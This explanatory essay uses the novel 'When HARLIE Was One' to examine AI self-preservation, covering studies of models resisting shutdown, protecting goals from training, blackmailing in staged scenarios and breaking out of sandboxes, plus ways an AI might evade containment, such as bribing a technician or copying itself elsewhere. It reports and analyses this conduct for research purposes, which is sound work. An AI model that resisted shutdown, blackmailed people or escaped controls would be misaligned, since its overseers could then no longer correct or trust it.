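The method worked almost perfectly in the grid, but Thorstad points out that the neutral agent still chooses at random however many coins the longer game offers. A HARLIE built like this would have answered Auberson as well as it could until the board switched it off. It would have had no reason of its own to look for a way to avoid shutdown, and the company would never have seen the plans for the G.O.D.

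### Tests on real systems

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems.

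The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues that a safe superintelligence must not care about its own survival, reports that Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials and that the highest rate of resistance under an explicit order not to interfere with shutdown was 97%.

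Critics thought that the models were confused, because they had been asked to finish a task and to allow a shutdown but not told what allowing it involved. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test on three leading models and told them that they could comply by continuing to run the command. The models stopped resisting. They also stopped when told that the developers were going to erase the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model that was trying to save itself should have resisted harder on hearing that.

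This is good evidence that the models were not trying to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which doesn't require that they were. A model that bypasses a shutdown to finish its assignment is doing roughly what he predicted. The DeepMind result shows that these models also tended to follow the user's instructions, and did so more once the request was clear to them. Thorstad adds that most of the thirteen models gave little trouble, that the task could not have harmed anyone, and that Grok 4 already had a reputation for being unsafe. These are fair reasons not to base a theory of catastrophe on a single experiment.

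HARLIE's situation is closest to the version of Palisade's test in which models get no instruction to comply with shutdown. In Novotny's account, nobody asks HARLIE to accept a shutdown. Auberson gives it the task of earning its keep, and HARLIE sets about finishing it. A plain request to accept shutdown might have changed its behaviour, as it did for most of the real models.

Newer tests try to separate a machine's loyalty to its task from partiality towards itself. *Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark, TBSP, in which a model decides whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another. Sometimes the model plays the current system and sometimes the proposed replacement. The merits of switching are the same in both roles, so a model that cared only about the work should reach the same verdict each time. If it invents switching costs when it would be replaced,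 but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, the testers infer a bias towards self-preservation.

In October 2026, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that its developers might use its answers as training material. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They noticed it while reading transcripts of routine tests. The model considered, for instance, that a bad action now could become a habit later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not been trying to bring the reasoning out.

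In the reported cases, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. This is worrying, even if it sounds harmless or admirable, because a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. It would behave well during training so that training left its goals alone, then pursue them afterwards. Protecting goals counts as self-preservation in the wide sense, which includes avoiding alteration, although GLM-5.3 showed no particular wish to keep running. HARLIE has to think this way all the time because it writes its own program, so whenever it decides how to act, it may also be deciding what it will be like later.

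The origin of the habit in GLM-5.3 is uncertain. Højmark and Newman guess that it grew out of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. They suggest that the model first learned to work out what the training rewarded, then began to think about what the training would do to it. Their explanation doesn't involve an engineer's design or a library of old stories.

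### Learning it from books

HARLIE claims to have read practically everything, and according to the hostile *Book Review*, *Frankenstein* comes up several times in Release 2.0. Anyone who had read that much would have met a great many people who do not want to die, and a smaller number of artificial creatures, most of whom get on badly with their makers. HARLIE might have concluded that thinking beings cling to life.

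Today's language models begin in much the same way. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they learn to predict a vast amount of human text, including science fiction and articles warning that AI will resist its owners. Developers then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. If most of the machines in the text fight for survival, a model asked to play an AI might play one that does the same.

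Researchers can easily train a model to talk this way on purpose. In one experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), they trained models on written answers that argued for the models' continued operation. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", conceded that the model was not biologically alive, then explained what shutdown would destroy, including unfinished work. The researchers then put the models through 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar topics, each up to eight turns long, and a separate AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The models trained on rewritten answers of this kind scored highest. In one conversation that the judge scored 8, the model pleaded openly but did not refuse or deceive, as HARLIE does when it is behaving well.

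That experiment shows that a model can learn the wish from examples written to teach it. Testing whether models also learn it from ordinary text is harder, because researchers have to control the training data from the beginning. To do this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small language model on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile references to intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, including news stories, science fiction passages and film plots. In one set of these documents, the AIs behaved badly in a difficult situation, and in the other they behaved well.

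The researchers then gave each model several thousand short scenarios with two possible actions, where the bad one typically helped the AI survive, gain resources or avoid shutdown. They wrote the invented documents to match one group of these scenarios and held back a second group, drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect spread.

| What the model read | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, held-back questions |
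|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI made the models worse, as the suspicion about science fiction predicts. But extra stories of wicked machines added only six points on the matched questions and nothing on the others, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained plenty. Stories of good machines had a far larger effect. After all four models had the same later training and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on stories of good machines still chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Strangely, the model trained on extra stories of wicked machines also did better after the later training than the one trained on ordinary text.

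The results are limited evidence about HARLIE. Choosing between two printed answers is very different from reprogramming a stranger's computer, and the questions covered deceit and flattery as well as survival. The filter also removed more than 9% of the pretraining documents, so the filtered model missed much besides frightening stories.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a much larger system. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented office scenarios to avoid shutdown, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. The behaviour became rarer as the company's reward training went on, which suggested that it came from something earlier, and not from that training accidentally encouraging it, as they had first suspected. They concluded that the assistant's safety training had covered little besides ordinary chat. In an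 unfamiliar drama, the model fell back on what it expected an AI in a story to do, and it had most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. Models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the name Claude cued the character they were trained to play.

To reduce the blackmail, the researchers generated new stories in which an AI acts on the principles that Anthropic has written down for Claude. The stories did not mention blackmail. Together with documents explaining those principles, they cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This shows that a model's idea of how AIs behave affects what it does under threat. It does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

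Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples worked better when the examples included reasons. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This finding might have helped Auberson. According to the hostile critic, when Auberson objects to HARLIE's blackmail in Release 2.0, he assumes that it is wrong and does not argue for it.

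### HARLIE's account of itself

HARLIE's own words fit the instrumental explanation best. In the hostile critic's account of Release 2.0, it says that it wants to solve humanity's problems and be of service. In the 1972 plot, as Novotny tells it, HARLIE wants to understand the irrational human race and learn what people are for. It can do none of this once the company has sold its parts, so a separate fear of death isn't needed to explain its wish to keep running. *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, the 2019 blog review, quotes a verse from "Oracle for a White Rabbit" in which the phrase "always and forever never ending" describes circles, though out of context it might seem to express a longing for immortality.

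The critic's suspicion that HARLIE really wants power is consistent with this. Power, like staying on, helps with almost any goal, so a machine that sincerely wanted to solve everyone's problems would want a lot of it.

HARLIE also shows signs of something more human. In Release 2.0, it is unhappy that the G.O.D. will put it out of reach of Auberson and the others, whom a pure problem-solver would have no reason to miss. McCarthy would presumably have said that someone had deliberately programmed this unhappiness in.

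HARLIE's explanations also can't rule out that it got the wish from its reading. The models trained to argue for their own survival also talked about unfinished work, because they had learned to do so from their training text. HARLIE has read more arguments than anyone alive, so it could give an excellent reason for staying on whether or not that reason motivated it.

Offering HARLIE a replacement would be a better test of why it wants to keep running than anything it could tell Auberson. If HARLIE wanted only to see the problems solved, it should step aside for a machine that solved them better. The directors never make the offer because they have no such machine. HARLIE designs one, the G.O.D., but does not propose to step aside for it. In Novotny's account, the G.O.D. will be useful chiefly to HARLIE.

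## How HARLIE reaches other computers by telephone

HARLIE wants to keep running, but a computer in a laboratory can do little to ensure that unless it can reach something outside. HARLIE can do so through a telephone line, and the 1972 text includes a conversation about what a program could do with one.

### A computer that makes its own calls

Around 1970 most computers were not connected to one another. People brought them jobs on punched cards and came back later for the printed results. But two computers could exchange information over the ordinary telephone network if each had a modem, a device that turns a computer's ones and zeros into tones and back. Usually a person dialled the number, but a computer with an automatic dialling link could place the call itself, detect the tone of another modem, and hang up if a person answered.

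In "The Scarred Man", a May 1970 short story by the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford, a computer dials seven-digit numbers at random until it reaches "a fellow computer of the same type as itself". The type matters because each maker's machines had their own basic instructions, so a program written for one make would not run on another. Benford reprinted the story in *The Scarred Man Returns* with an afterword from 1999.

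The lines were also slow. A common modem sent about 30 characters a second, so a page of text took over a minute. The answering computer had to accept commands from an unknown caller, and many computers required an account name and a password. Both Benford and Gerrold ignored this difficulty.

### VIRUS and VACCINE

In the 1972 conversation, one character reminds another of an old program called VIRUS, which the second vaguely remembers as a sort of computer disease. The network security researcher Steven Bellovin quoted much of the conversation in his 1992 newsgroup post *Re: Viruses DO belong here!*, and noted that he was using the original version, not Release 2.0.

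A biological virus is "a piece of renegade genetic information" that gets into a cell and forces it to make more viruses instead of its normal protein. The VIRUS program does much the same to a computer. Once someone puts it into a machine with an automatic dialling link, it dials numbers at random until another such machine answers. It reprograms the second machine with a copy of itself, then erases itself from the first. The second machine then does the same to a third, and so on.

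In this form, VIRUS is on only one computer at a time. That would make it frustrating to track down, because a technician who traced it to a machine might find that it had already moved on. But VIRUS would be lost if a call failed after the first machine had erased its copy and before the second had a working one. If one call in a hundred failed this way, VIRUS would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred moves.

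In the novel, VIRUS spreads more widely after a call that is faulty or ends too soon garbles the program, and copies start to appear without the order to erase themselves. Gerrold put that order at the end of the program, which makes technical sense because a machine has to finish sending a program before deleting it, and a call that breaks off early loses the end first. The damaged copy stays where it is and sends out more copies with the same defect. The speaker says every computer with a telephone link would eventually have the program.

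Benford says in his afterword that evolution would favour a program that copies itself, and the garbled VIRUS is a good example. An intact copy leaves at most one successor, while a damaged one can leave any number, so damaged copies soon outnumber intact ones without anybody intending it.

VIRUS's author also wrote VACCINE, a program he would charge for. He would have had few customers while VIRUS kept erasing itself, since only one computer at a time needed the cure. Benford's crooks, Sapiro and Garner, have a more profitable scheme because their program, also called VIRUS, never erases itself. It steals a few seconds of computing time at random moments and charges them to other people's accounts. The owners assume that the machine is faulty, so the two men arrive as consultants and remove the program for a large fee, using a cure that Sapiro calls VACCINE. Sooner or later an untreated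 computer telephones a treated one and reinfects it, and the owners hire the two men again.

Real programmers soon did something similar without the fees. Benford's column *Future Tense* describes Creeper, a program that copied itself across the research network ARPANET in the early 1970s and displayed a taunting message on users' screens. Other users quickly wrote Reaper, which erased it.

According to the end of the passage, someone could use VIRUS to raid any computer for information without being detected, or to falsify or scramble what it found there. "Without being detected" is an exaggeration. In Benford's story, programmers notice that their standard jobs are taking longer, and a computer that calls unknown numbers all day would also run up a large telephone bill.

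### How fast it could spread

A round is the time one copy needs to find a new machine. If VIRUS erases itself properly, there is one copy after every round. Without the erase order, each copy stays put and adds another, so the number doubles every round, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds and 1,048,576 after twenty.

How long a program takes to find another computer by random dialling depends on how often it calls. There are ten million possible seven-digit numbers. If 10,000 of them lead to a suitable computer, a random call succeeds one time in a thousand. Benford's computer makes a call about every twenty minutes, or 72 a day, so it takes about two weeks on average to find one. A program that called once a minute would need about 17 hours.

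| Suitable computers among ten million numbers | Calls per success, on average | Length of a round at one call every 20 minutes | Length of a round at one call a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 33 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 14 days | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 139 days | 7 days |

Growth also stops once every machine has the program. With 10,000 computers, twelve rounds produce 4,096 copies, which takes about five and a half months at Benford's pace. In the story, Garner calculates that the program will reach half of the company's computers in North America in five months, so Benford either did a similar calculation or made a good guess. After the halfway point, the spread slows because more and more calls reach machines that already have the program.

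Benford's figure, however, overlooks area codes. A seven-digit call reaches only telephones in the caller's own area, and calling elsewhere on the continent takes three more digits. If the same 10,000 computers were scattered over a hundred areas, a program dialling at random would need 100,000 calls for each success, which would take nearly four years at Benford's pace. Random dialling works only where computers are common, and they were rare in 1970.

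According to Bradner's 1989 slides, *Worms, Viruses, etc*, the worm that spread across the Internet on 2 November 1988 found other computers by looking in files on the machine it had already entered, so it did not have to guess numbers. It carried versions of itself for two kinds of computer and tried passwords from a list of 432 common ones. The first traces appeared at Cornell University at 5:01 p.m. Berkeley noticed the worm at 7:04, and by 9:00 it was in most of Stanford's roughly 2,500 Unix computers.

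The worm had a rule that did roughly the job of VIRUS's erase order. Six times out of seven, a new copy checked whether another was already running on the same machine, and if so, one of the two shut down. The seventh time it didn't check. The worm's author had written in this exception, so it wasn't the result of a garbled telephone transmission. It let copies pile up until they overloaded the computers and crashed some of them, which is how people discovered the worm.

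### Who thought of it first

Bellovin copied out the passage because people usually credited John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose in a network. Bellovin (2003), in *Re: Bell Labs or Microsoft security?*, made the case for Gerrold again. According to Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, the Oxford English Dictionary also cites Gerrold's novel for the word "virus". Mullins wants the dictionary to include Benford's story, at least in brackets, since VIRUS there names a single program, not a kind of program. Benford thinks Gerrold and Brunner picked up the idea from him. Gerrold's text mentions a science fiction writer who wrote a story about such a program, and Benford fits that description.

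The remaining doubt comes from Tim May's reply to Bellovin on an Internet mailing list, *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*. May recalled that Gerrold and his publisher had cut the virus section from the 1972 book, then restored some of it in later printings after Brunner had made the subject popular. He warned that his memory might be faulty. If he was right, Gerrold didn't publish the idea before Brunner, but Benford still did. A copy printed before 1975 could settle the question, but a 1972 copyright date can't, because later printings would carry the same date.

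### What HARLIE does with the line

HARLIE can choose whom to call and what to do there, whereas VIRUS, which is somebody else's program, dials at random. In Novotny's account of the 1972 plot, HARLIE connects to computers outside the company and reprograms them, but Novotny doesn't say whose computers they are. According to the 2019 blog review, HARLIE intends to support itself by controlling other machines.

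HARLIE does at least read on an enormous scale. The hostile *Book Review* of Release 2.0 describes HARLIE as having escaped "the paddock of the laboratory" to gather every piece of information that mankind has ever produced. This would matter little to a library, but a hospital or a bank has records that its customers would pay to keep private, and in this version HARLIE is willing to use blackmail.

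Changing a program is worse, because the owner keeps trusting the machine. If HARLIE altered a firm's payroll program, the clerks would have no reason to check each cheque against the old rules. HARLIE could also do damage by accident, because the line noise that garbled VIRUS could corrupt its messages too. A careful programmer guards against this by sending a total calculated from the whole message, so that the receiving computer can repeat the calculation and reject the message if the totals differ. HARLIE could easily do that, but the owners of the other computers would have to trust that it had.

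HARLIE has 180,000 feet of specifications for the G.O.D. printed, probably without depending on the telephone. At the usual six lines to the inch, that is about 13 million lines. If each line held 60 characters, an ordinary modem would have needed some 300 days to send them. The company's branches across the country are soon in an uproar about the plans, but they can't have received the full text over one ordinary line.

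How Auberson finds out is a little suspicious. Novotny thinks HARLIE wants its activities known, and puts "discovers" in quotation marks when describing how Auberson learns of the letters to Kroft. HARLIE may feel guilty about its secrets, or it may expect Auberson to forgive them and prefer that he hear early. Either way, Auberson knows about the outside computers because HARLIE was careless or let him know, not because he was watching it, and he can't tell what else it might be doing.

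### Whether pulling the plug would still work

HARLIE can run a stranger's computer by telephone while its own mind stays in the laboratory. If the company cut HARLIE's power, the stranger's computer would get no more instructions from it. To move into that computer, HARLIE would have to put a copy there that could think and remember as it does. The company could then shut down the original without ending HARLIE. The VIRUS program moves by copying itself, which leaves the question of whether HARLIE ever does the same.

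Going by readers' accounts, neither version seems to include a hidden copy of HARLIE. In Novotny's summary of the 1972 plot, HARLIE reprograms other machines, but Auberson still goes into the board meeting sure that HARLIE is doomed. In Release 2.0, according to the hostile critic, HARLIE's reach extends around the world, yet Auberson is so depressed at the thought of its death that he cannot make love. He might not know about a copy, but HARLIE also behaves as if it has none, since with one it would have less need to win over the board.

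HARLIE has a good reason to stay where it is, because it thinks with judgment circuits, which Gerrold invented, and the ordinary computers it reaches by telephone have none. In a 1976 letter to Gerrold, John McCarthy dismissed the idea that such components mattered much. His view implies that HARLIE's program could run on any large enough computer, so its escape would be more dangerous than Gerrold made it.

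Sending the program would still take a very long time. An ordinary modem takes about three hours and forty minutes to send a novel of 400,000 characters, and would take more than four centuries to send a million books of that length. HARLIE could leave the library behind and send only the part of itself that thinks, if it knew which part that was. It could also send a short program that did a single job. Such a program could keep running after HARLIE's death and might even carry out a threat, so shutting HARLIE down would not necessarily undo what it had done to other people's machines.

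### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy doubted that HARLIE could get at the telephone network. He thought tamper-proof interfaces could be built, though he admitted that many programmers disagreed. An interface here is the boundary where a computer's messages pass to the outside, and it is tamper-proof if nothing the computer sends can change which messages get through. For example, if the company had put HARLIE's dialling device in a separate box with ten permitted numbers wired into it, HARLIE could have called only those ten, whatever program it wrote.

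McCarthy made one exception. The company would have to keep the computer room physically secure, because otherwise someone could connect another line. He suggested a more plausible plot in which HARLIE would "bribe or gull a technician" into connecting one. HARLIE could help the technician with his sex life by writing his love letters, planning his seductions and keeping track of what he had told each girlfriend. Gerrold already had most of this in the book, since HARLIE arranges a romance for Auberson, but he did not use it to explain how HARLIE gets telephone access.

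Fifty years later, AI companies test models inside sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep a model away from real systems, and their experience partly supports McCarthy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reports on a search through records of its recent tests. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find mistakes in how people had set up sandboxes, and models had made use of these, though without compromising any outside system.

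Human error was enough to give other models access to outside computers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), some of Anthropic's most powerful models, including Mythos 5, got into real systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

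The models' assignment could explain these break-ins without any wish to survive. A model's task in a cybersecurity test is typically to get into computers, and the open connection let it reach real ones. Just by continuing its task, a model could end up in a stranger's system.

HARLIE's tampering with other computers can look like overzealous work. Auberson has told it to earn its keep, access to other people's computers helps it do that, and nobody has programmed in a list of permitted phone numbers. But HARLIE also knows that it will die if it fails, so its overseers can't assume that zeal is its only motive.

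Anthropic has also built a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Handley could have built something similar for HARLIE's telephone line, and Auberson would then have heard about the calls without waiting for a hint from HARLIE.

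## How HARLIE works on the people around him

HARLIE can get into other computers through its telephone line, but the company's directors will decide whether to shut it down, partly on what Auberson tells them. Its survival therefore depends on what a handful of people think and feel. HARLIE talks to Auberson every day and finds him a lover, Annie Stimson. It writes letters to Kroft, the scientist whose invention made HARLIE possible. In Release 2.0, it also turns to blackmail.

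Some of this is manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceit, pressure or hidden steering rather than by reasons the person can weigh. Two tests help sort the cases. The first is whether the influence would still work if the person knew what HARLIE was doing and what it hoped to gain. The second is whether the person could refuse without HARLIE punishing them for it. A lie fails the first test because it stops working once the victim sees through it. Blackmail passes the first test, since the victim has to understand the threat, but fails the second. HARLIE can have a great deal to gain and still pass both, just as a job applicant can make good arguments even though everyone at the interview knows how much they want the job.

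### Father and son

Auberson's job is to teach HARLIE, but HARLIE also teaches him a great deal. They type to each other at length about the meaning of life and how people know they are in love. A Goodreads reader of the 1972 text calls HARLIE perhaps Auberson's best friend, and the synopsis on Worlds Without End says that HARLIE "made Auberson more of a human being". HARLIE benefits from the talks too, because it is curious about people, as it already was in "Oracle for a White Rabbit", and needs Auberson to keep defending it.

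Another Goodreads reader copied out a maxim from Release 2.0 that begins "You can't bludgeon people with truth" and goes on to say that the best anyone can do is leave people room to find the truth for themselves. Good teachers do this. For example, a geometry teacher can lead a class to Pythagoras's theorem using only questions, and the pupils believe the theorem because they have checked each step. But a salesman can also ask a father whether he loves his children, then what would become of them if he died, until the father thinks that buying life insurance was his own idea. Teaching becomes steering when the questioner needs one particular answer and would change the subject if the other person began to reach a different one.

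By this standard, HARLIE is not steering when it asks what human beings are for. It has no answer in mind and gains little from any particular reply. Whether it is alive matters more to it, because a "no" from Auberson could end its existence. But Auberson knows what is at stake, since he told HARLIE about the threat. HARLIE's arguments for its own life are therefore as open as the job applicant's, and Auberson can weigh them.

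Auberson's fondness for HARLIE is harder to correct for. Affection adds nothing to the argument that HARLIE is a person, but it can make the argument feel stronger, even if HARLIE never meant to win him over. According to one Goodreads reader, the pair's talks about love in the original version lead them, about three-quarters of the way through, to complementary definitions of love, which explain how people can fall out of love without having been mistaken in the first place. The hostile *Book Review* of Release 2.0 finds that these talks settle nothing, but that HARLIE sounds so assured that an incautious reader will think they do. Auberson could easily make the same mistake.

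The same critic complains that "know", "knowing" and "knowledge" appear some 637 times in the novel, yet neither HARLIE nor Auberson ever asks what knowledge is. The question has a practical side for Auberson, who needs a way to tell whether HARLIE means what it types. He can't hear a tone of voice or watch a face, only read the words on the paper, and HARLIE has read more books about winning people's trust than any psychologist. Another Goodreads reader concludes that Auberson never gets a grip on the machine and only imagines that he is dealing with it as an equal.

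HARLIE's affection may still be real. In Release 2.0, HARLIE is sorry that the G.O.D. will separate it from Auberson, even though the board has already approved the machine and Auberson has little left to give. A flatterer would have lost interest by then. The critic is unconvinced and thinks HARLIE chose power over love. The critic uses Thomas Aquinas's definition of love, willing the good of another for the sake of the good. HARLIE's secrets and threats are hard to square with that definition, though many sons lie to fathers they love.

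### The romance with Annie

HARLIE's matchmaking between Auberson and Annie could serve several purposes. HARLIE can't touch anyone, so the closest it can get to a love affair is one between two people it can question. Auberson would presumably be happier and grateful. Annie is also Dorne's executive secretary, and a chairman's secretary sees his letters and diary. Novotny, in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, does not report that HARLIE uses her as a source of information, but she would be a very useful friend for it to have in the chairman's office.

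Auberson knows what HARLIE is up to, because the matchmaking is obvious, and he could have declined to see Annie. He falls in love with her anyway, so HARLIE's influence works even though Auberson knows about it. Annie's case is less clear, because none of the published accounts reveals whether she knows that a computer helped start her romance. People who introduce two friends don't usually announce their intentions either, but HARLIE's survival depends on one of the two people he is bringing together.

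The affair therefore comes close to passing both checks, but it still damages Auberson as an overseer. A judge may not accept a holiday from a defendant, even if the gift is sincere and everyone knows about it, because gratitude affects judges whether or not they notice it. HARLIE has given Auberson something worth far more than a holiday, and the company relies on Auberson to say whether HARLIE is safe.

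It also deprives the company of a possible critic. Annie sees the directors' side every working day and hears Auberson's in the evenings, so nobody is better placed to notice when either side is fooling itself. In Release 2.0 she turns white as Auberson enthuses to the board about the G.O.D. The hostile critic expected her to take him aside afterwards and raise doubts, but she never does. Eden wanted her to double-cross her lover. Several Goodreads readers think she exists only so that Auberson can find out what love is. This weak characterisation also makes HARLIE's plan look safer than it would be, since a more fully drawn Annie might have gone to Dorne.

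### The letters to Kroft

HARLIE has been writing to Kroft without telling Auberson. According to *Books*, which spells the name Krofft, Kroft is shocked to learn that the colleague he has been corresponding with is a computer, the product of his own invention.

HARLIE may never have lied to Kroft. Anyone who receives an intelligent letter about physics assumes that a person wrote it, especially around 1970, and HARLIE only had to leave that assumption uncorrected. HARLIE could defend this quite well. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen so that the judges hear only the playing, and Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that people judge a machine by its typed conversation for much the same reason. If Kroft had known from the start that HARLIE was a machine, he might have studied the letters as symptoms instead of answering them as a colleague.

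Judges at a blind orchestra audition know about the screen, and the questioner in Turing's game knows that one of the players is a machine, but Kroft had not agreed to any such concealment. His shock suggests that he would have treated the letters differently if he had known who was writing them, so HARLIE was not open with him. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide what they are in order to sell people something or influence an election. That law probably would not have covered HARLIE's letters, because a company board vote is not an election in the law's sense.

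Reviewers disagree about how much HARLIE planned. Kroft is a large shareholder, and his support later decides the vote on the G.O.D. According to *Books*, he comes to the rescue inadvertently, while Novotny says HARLIE has been "pulling the strings all along". If *Books* is right about the order of events, Kroft already knows what HARLIE is when he takes its side, so the deception has tainted only the way they met.

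Auberson has more to complain of than Kroft. He can judge an argument that HARLIE makes to him and, with some effort, allow for his fondness for HARLIE, but he can do nothing about letters he hasn't seen. HARLIE wrote to the inventor of its brain without asking Auberson's permission, which he would very likely have given.

### The blackmail in Release 2.0

The two reviewers who mention blackmail were reading Release 2.0. Novotny's summary of the 1972 plot leaves it out, but the first version may still have included it. The hostile critic writes of HARLIE's use of blackmail, so HARLIE makes the threat himself rather than giving Auberson secrets to use. Neither reviewer names the victim or the secret. The directors are the most likely targets, since they can shut him down.

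HARLIE would easily have found material for blackmail, because it reads files in computers far outside the laboratory, and in the 1970s owners guarded them badly. *Machine Takeover*, a 1977 book by Frank George, warned about large databases, their poor security and the blackmail they made possible, according to a 1978 review carried by American Scientist (2012). Gerrold gives a human blackmailer's opportunity to a machine that doesn't tire of reading.

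Legal philosophers have long argued about why blackmail is wrong, since it can combine two acts that are lawful separately. A journalist may publish the truth about a director's love affair, and a lobbyist may ask the same director for his vote. But a lobbyist who offers silence about the affair in return for the vote commits a crime. One good explanation is that the bargain makes the director think about how his wife would react when he should be deciding whether HARLIE is worth its cost.

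The hostile critic treats Auberson's anger as an instinct, a sense that the affection between him and HARLIE is fading. Instinct was unlikely to impress HARLIE, which calls morality "an artifice--an invention" in a line that a Goodreads reader quotes from the original text. Auberson might have done better with a practical argument, which he doesn't make. Directors who vote out of fear will switch HARLIE off as soon as the secret comes out some other way, whereas directors who believe HARLIE is valuable will keep it running without any threat. The blackmail also proves Elzer right about the machine.

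Auberson also has private reasons to be angry. He is HARLIE's advocate, so any votes HARLIE wins by threats help his side. He is also sleeping with the chairman's secretary while he asks the chairman for money, and HARLIE knows about the affair because it brought them together. None of the reviewers describes HARLIE threatening Auberson with this, but once it has threatened somebody else, he has to see its kindness to him differently.

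### Blackmail in the laboratory

Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put real models in a position much like HARLIE's. Their study, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested sixteen models from several developers in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model runs an email account and has the goal of promoting American industry. It learns from the messages that an executive named Kyle is having an affair, and that he is going to wipe the model at five that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal. The researchers did not tell the model to act on either fact.

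Each model went through the scenario 100 times. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost never resorted to blackmail when nobody threatened to replace them and their goal agreed with the company's. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, given along with other warnings, cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

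Lynch and colleagues pointed out the weaknesses of their staging. They had written the story to leave few harmless ways out. The prompt also put the affair and the wipe close together, and a model trained on fiction may predict that a secret mentioned early in a story will matter later. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) objected more broadly to research on AI scheming. They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and overestimated how much the animals understood.

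Another result complicates the objection that the scenario was artificial. The researchers ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed Kyle 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. If the model was reporting its beliefs accurately, staged tests make it look better behaved than it would be in a real situation. But the model may have reasoned more carefully in the runs where it spotted the test, and that careful reasoning might also have led it away from blackmail.

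The researchers gave these models the information about Kyle's affair, whereas HARLIE in Release 2.0 has gathered most of the world's information and would have to pick out the one fact that mattered. This is harder, but it also means that HARLIE does not need a researcher to put the two messages side by side. The experiment makes HARLIE's attempt at blackmail much more believable than it must have seemed in 1988. It does not show whether the blackmail would have worked, because Kyle is fictional and, unlike a real director, could not confess to his wife or call the security department.

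Later models have mostly stopped resorting to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues, who trained Claude on stories of well-behaved AIs and on the reasons for behaving well, report that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in this test. These models are more capable than Claude Opus 4, so blackmail does not simply increase with capability. They may also be better at recognising a test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more. Even so, the fall in blackmail is good news for anyone in Auberson's position, because it suggests that an overseer can train a machine not to do it.

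### Open argument and stealth

HARLIE's ordinary method is conversation, and here the evidence is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter for HARLIE's case because it needs people to act and make some personal sacrifice, and a person can agree politely with a canvasser without donating.

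An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain the machines' advantage. Almost 77,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to a person's details made little difference. The models persuaded best when they packed their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. HARLIE may therefore gain less from knowing Auberson intimately than from having read so much. The loss of accuracy is a bad sign for the directors, who can't check much of what HARLIE tells them.

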